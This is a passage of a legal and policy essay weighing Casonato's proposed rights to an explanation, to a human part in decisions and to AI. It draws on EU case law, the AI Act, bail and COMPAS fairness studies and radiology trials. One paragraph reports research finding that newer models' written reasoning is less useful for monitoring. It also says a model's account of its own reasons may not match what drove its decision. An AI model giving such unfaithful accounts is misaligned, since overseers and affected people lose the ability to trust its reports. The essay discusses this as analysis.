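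This fits Casonato's definition quite well. He wants an understandable description, not "a technical detailed exposition", of the logic that led the machine to decide "in one way rather than another". Those last words suggest a comparison, which the bank can make without examining the software's inner workings. It changes Marta's debts, keeps everything else the same, runs the software again and sees whether the answer changes.

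The method works for a model with twenty inputs, but if a large language model reads Marta's bank statements and a letter about her plans, there are far too many possible changes to try. The bank could ask the model for its reasons, but a fluent answer would not prove that those reasons produced the decision.

### The objection from impossibility

In the Italian article, Casonato reports that some experts consider the burden this right imposes technically unsustainable or impossible. He replies that researchers are working to make machine learning transparent or to replace it with systems that are easier to follow, and that technical difficulty should not stand in the way of so important a right. The chapter repeats this reply almost unchanged.

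Casonato supports this reply with a paper by the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), but Rudin agrees with only half of it. Casonato welcomes both explanations of black boxes and replacements for them, while Rudin distrusts the explanations because they may not match what the model does, and wants people to use interpretable models from the start.

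Casonato's reply works much better as a condition on use. Read literally, it fails, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But no bank has to use a black box to decide on loans, so the law can require banks to use a system they can explain or leave the decision to their staff. For loans, this may reduce accuracy only slightly, since simple models often predict about as well as complex ones from tables of financial data.

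A strict right to an explanation could do more harm in medicine. Casonato praises algorithms that compare scans more accurately than any doctor. If the most accurate system were also the hardest to understand, such a right would deny patients the better diagnosis. Many patients would reasonably prefer a well-tested black box to a doctor who clearly explains a wrong diagnosis. Marta, by contrast, needs reasons so that she can contest a refusal. Casonato adjusts privacy to the field in which it applies, and he should have done the same with the right to an explanation.

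### What researchers can now see inside

Research on what happens inside neural networks, called interpretability, has progressed since 2021 but has not removed the objection. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they work together. The team now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

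Lindsey also gives a reason to distrust a model's account of itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If this trend continues, Marta's bank will learn less about a refusal from reading its software's written reasoning.

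Other results are more encouraging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers, between the input and the answer. They present the work as preliminary. Such a tool might one day show that a loan model was representing an applicant's nationality although nobody had entered it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that individual neurons, long thought too tangled to study directly, are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

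The black box is therefore less opaque than Casonato believed, but a description of a neuron still falls far short of a reason Marta could use. If his right required a complete record of the machine's steps, large models would still not meet it. But he asks only for an intelligible account of why the result went one way, so the objection is much weaker, and it fails for simple scoring systems.

### The Court of Justice and Article 86

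The EU Court of Justice adopted a similar standard on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances too weak. CK asked how the agency had reached this result, and the dispute over its answer eventually reached the Court.

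The Court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step will do. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result, which is what Marta's letter does. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Casonato had concentrated on complexity, but the ruling also deals with secrecy.

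This right under the GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a person or organisation makes based on the output of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, recruitment or the administration of justice. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It is narrower than Casonato's proposal, which covers every AI decision with a significant effect, whatever the type of system.

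The organisation that uses the system must give this explanation, but it may depend on its supplier for the facts. Article 13 is meant to help by requiring suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can understand the output (Pavlidis 2026, *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*). In 2023 Casonato treated the draft of Article 13 as a new form of informed consent, but it helps Marta only indirectly, by informing the bank.

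The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 86, which applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, together with Article 13, until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 before then. If they can, a bank may have to give Marta an explanation before its supplier has to give the bank the information needed to write it.

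The AI Act will apply to high-risk systems on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Marta's bank buys its software before then and does not change its design, it may never owe her an explanation under Article 86. She would then have to rely on the GDPR, and the bank could dispute her claim by showing that an employee had genuinely made the decision.

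## Equality and the right to a human part in decisions

Casonato's third right is to a decision with a significant human component. Marta would have this if an employee actually decided on her loan. Casonato wants the right partly because machines can discriminate, but he also thinks they can make the treatment of people more equal, and the chapter gives evidence for both.

### How software can reduce inequality or hide it

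Casonato expects AI to help the patients who most need it. Software that compares thousands of scans at once can speed up an urgent diagnosis and shorten the wait for everyone else. His main counter-example is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used past health spending as a measure of need, but providers spend less on Black patients, so Black patients tended to be much sicker than white patients with the same score.

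This program could have predicted spending perfectly and still produced unfair results for Black patients, because its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. Casonato wants lawyers, ethicists and sociologists to work alongside programmers, and such a team might well have caught the mistake. In 2023 Casonato added that cleaning the data is necessary but not enough, since accurate data can also lead to discriminatory results.

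Casonato also wants to link the right to privacy with non-discrimination, so that together they can justify a ban on facial recognition even in public places. In the 2019 Italian article, he noted that the technology's accuracy varies with ethnicity and sex, and that San Francisco had forbidden even its police to use it. The AI Act imposes only a partial ban, prohibiting police from using live facial recognition in public places but allowing exceptions, such as searches for missing people. The two grounds for a ban can conflict, because software that recognised everyone equally well would end the discrimination but make the surveillance more thorough.

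### Bail in New York

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides, usually within minutes, whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether software could predict better than judges what defendants would do if released. They had records of about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, and trained a program on some and tested it on others. The program used facts such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record, but not race.

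Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and used the program to pick the riskiest for jail, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the program's choices with that judge's.

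In their simulation of a citywide policy, the program cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It also reduced racial disparities. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Violent crime fell too.

The main text of Casonato's Italian article swaps the two percentages, giving the fall in crime as over 40 per cent, but its footnote has them the right way round. The English chapter also has them the right way round, but gives them as 24.8 and 42.0 per cent, the figures in an earlier working paper.

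A program that discriminates less than judges can still discriminate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) also used New York data to study another bail algorithm, which did not have race as an input. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or commit a new offence. Other facts about the defendants had evidently served as proxies for race.

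### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute about such software concerns COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

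Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk regardless of race. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this, since 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates behind the accusation.

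Both sides had their facts broadly right. They disagreed about what fairness requires, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out, and a tool can rarely meet both requirements. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *C* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

*F* = *C* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V*.

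Suppose *C* and *V* are both 60 per cent in two groups of 100 people, but 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, the tool flags 30 reoffenders and 20 harmless people, so 40 per cent of the harmless people get a false alarm. In the second, it flags 12 reoffenders and 8 harmless people, so the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. A flag is equally strong evidence of reoffending in both groups, but harmless people in the first are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) credits Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova with proving that this conflict disappears only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal reoffending rates. Recorded reoffending rates may themselves be unfair if the police are quicker to arrest members of one group.

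Casonato reports ProPublica's findings accurately but omits Northpointe's defence, so his readers may conclude that better programming would solve the problem. Somebody would still have to choose which kind of equality matters more. His own theory suggests choosing equal false alarm rates, since constitutional rights protect the individual against the state, and scores that are accurate on average do not help a harmless person in jail. But equalising those rates would probably require different thresholds for different races, which many courts would reject as discrimination.

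COMPAS also gives little reason to use machines at all. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than badly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Results from the New York program therefore can't justify using COMPAS. This supports Casonato's warning that there are many "AIs".

### Assistance or replacement?

In opposing the replacement of human decisions, Casonato argues mainly against the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that machines would choose better than people because they are free of noise. Noise is unwanted variation in judgement, as when two judges give different sentences for the same offence, or one judge is harsher when tired. Casonato writes that noise makes human decisions "irreparably biased", but bias differs from noise in that it pushes decisions in one direction. The hospital program gave the same score to the same file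 every time, so it had no noise, but it was badly biased.

Kahneman's point is stronger than Casonato allows because it is about equality. If a sentence depends on which judge is on duty, the law does not treat like cases alike. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Casonato mentions without criticism a 2019 French law that forbids reusing judges' identities to evaluate or compare their decisions, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Such a law would make it hard to find out how much judges differ.

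Casonato makes three technical objections to replacing human decision-makers with AI. The first is that AI is good only at particular tasks and lacks general human ability. He observes that a robot struggles to tie shoes, and that image recognition software makes mistakes any person would notice. This objection is largely out of date for decisions made on paper, because a general-purpose model in late 2026 can read a case file, question the parties and draft a judgment.

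The objection that people build their own choices into machines still holds, as the hospital program shows, but it refutes only the claim that machines are neutral. A biased program may still be fairer than the official it replaces, so someone has to compare them. Casonato also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorems, which show that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved. This adds little, because neither a judge nor a program has to prove every truth to sentence an offender. His remaining technical objection, the black box, is now weaker for simple scoring systems but still serious for large models.

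Casonato concedes that technology might eventually overcome all three, so he ultimately relies on what he calls anthropological arguments, about human qualities like imagination, consciousness, empathy and doubt. The chapter as printed says that doubt and curiosity "do seem to me to fit AI's reasoning", but a "not" is evidently missing. It is risky to base a right on a list of things machines can't do. Nobody has shown that a machine feels empathy, but a patient or defendant might benefit more from attentive software than from a hurried official who could feel empathy but doesn't.

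Casonato's legal argument about courts is better. Since Magna Carta in 1215, the idea of judgment by one's peers has shaped the jury and due process, and a machine is not the defendant's equal, however clever it becomes. Italian, French and German courts also give judgment in the name of the people, and he asks whether a machine could ever speak for them. This argument concerns authority rather than ability, so technical progress does not weaken it. However, it applies mainly to courts, because we don't expect those who read X-rays or decide on loans to be our peers or to act in the name of the people.

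Casonato concludes that AI should assist people and that each kind of intelligence should do what it does best. By his own standard, AI's share of the work will grow as it improves.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The right to a human part covers public and private decisions. Besides the argument about peers, Casonato bases it on the machine's possible errors and bias, the need to give reasons for decisions, and the need to know who is responsible. An Italian administrative court held in 2019 that algorithms may not handle administrative procedures entirely by themselves.

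Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The Italian article discusses the exceptions for contract and consent, while the chapter discusses only consent. Casonato fears that people will give up this right as carelessly as they accept the terms of an app. He points out that the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced, had no exception for explicit consent.

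But Casonato leaves out a safeguard in the same article. When a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. If Marta had ticked a consent box, she could still ask a human to review the refusal. This is weaker than having a human involved from the start, because she has to know about the right and use it, and the reviewer begins with the machine's answer.

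The EU Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated scores and that the lender made any decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person has not objected. The ruling makes it harder to satisfy Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever outcome the score indicates.

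### Human oversight in the AI Act and Italian law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

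The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties, along with Article 13, to December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she also criticizes the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only bought time.

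Italy acted sooner with Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year. It allows only judges to decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what measures to adopt. In healthcare, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but medical professionals must make the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. These rules are very close to Casonato's idea that AI should assist human decision-makers without replacing them. But they cannot ensure that a busy judge will do more than approve an AI's draft.

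In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to use COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, in sentencing, partly because the judge still made the final decision. Casonato reports the criticism that the machine could in practice "capture" the decision, leaving the judge little discretion.

### Does a human part help?

Experiments suggest this worry is justified. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the very experienced got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

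Overruling the machine does not necessarily help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of American bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly links skill at forecasting with the ability to tell when a model will help. The value of a human part in decisions may therefore depend heavily on who the human is, which a right to "a human" does not take into account.

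The best evidence for radiologists and AI working together comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the scans and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

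These results are compatible with Dratsch's, because radiologists may follow bad advice too readily and still do better overall if bad advice is rare. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and it is strong evidence for adding AI to human judgement. But it had no group in which software decided alone, so it provides no evidence that the radiologists improved on the software.

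### The right to the hero and the right to AI

By 2023 Casonato had become more sceptical about human oversight. He asked how many officials could interpret a system that even its designers do not understand, and how many would take the personal risk of defying an output that most people assume is correct. He wrote that someone who did both would be "a true hero", so the right to human oversight would become a "right to the hero". In the 2021 chapter he had already warned of what the French jurist Antoine Garapon calls the "sheep effect", in which everyone follows the machine and nobody feels responsible.

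The training and authority that the AI Act requires address only part of this problem. Officials can blame the machine for a mistake if they followed it, but not if they overrode it. Employers could reduce the risk of overriding it by protecting staff who give sensible reasons for disagreeing. They could also add deliberate errors to the machine's output to see who notices, as airports show baggage screeners fake images of weapons.

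Casonato also proposes a right to a human environment. AI works best in surroundings designed for it, such as large airports where it guides the planes, and he fears that people will no longer feel at home in smart cities and automated houses. He compares this to King Midas, who starved because everything he touched turned to gold. The right is vague, since a device that one resident finds intrusive can be convenient for another, and it may work better as advice to town planners.

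Casonato's "right to AI" is more useful. Where AI has large benefits and small risks, he would reverse Article 22 and give people a right to a decision based on automated processing "in conjunction with human involvement". He connects this right with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on sharing in scientific advancement and its benefits. A woman whose local hospital still screens without AI could cite the Swedish trial to support such a claim, although someone would have to pay for the software.

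The right to AI and the right to a human part are compatible as long as people and machines do better together. They conflict when the human part makes decisions worse, as it did with most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm. Casonato's formula would still require a human in those cases, and some defendants would go to jail needlessly. A court might accept this to keep a judge who is answerable for the decision and can speak in the name of the people. That seems a much weaker reason for a patient to accept a less accurate reading of a scan.
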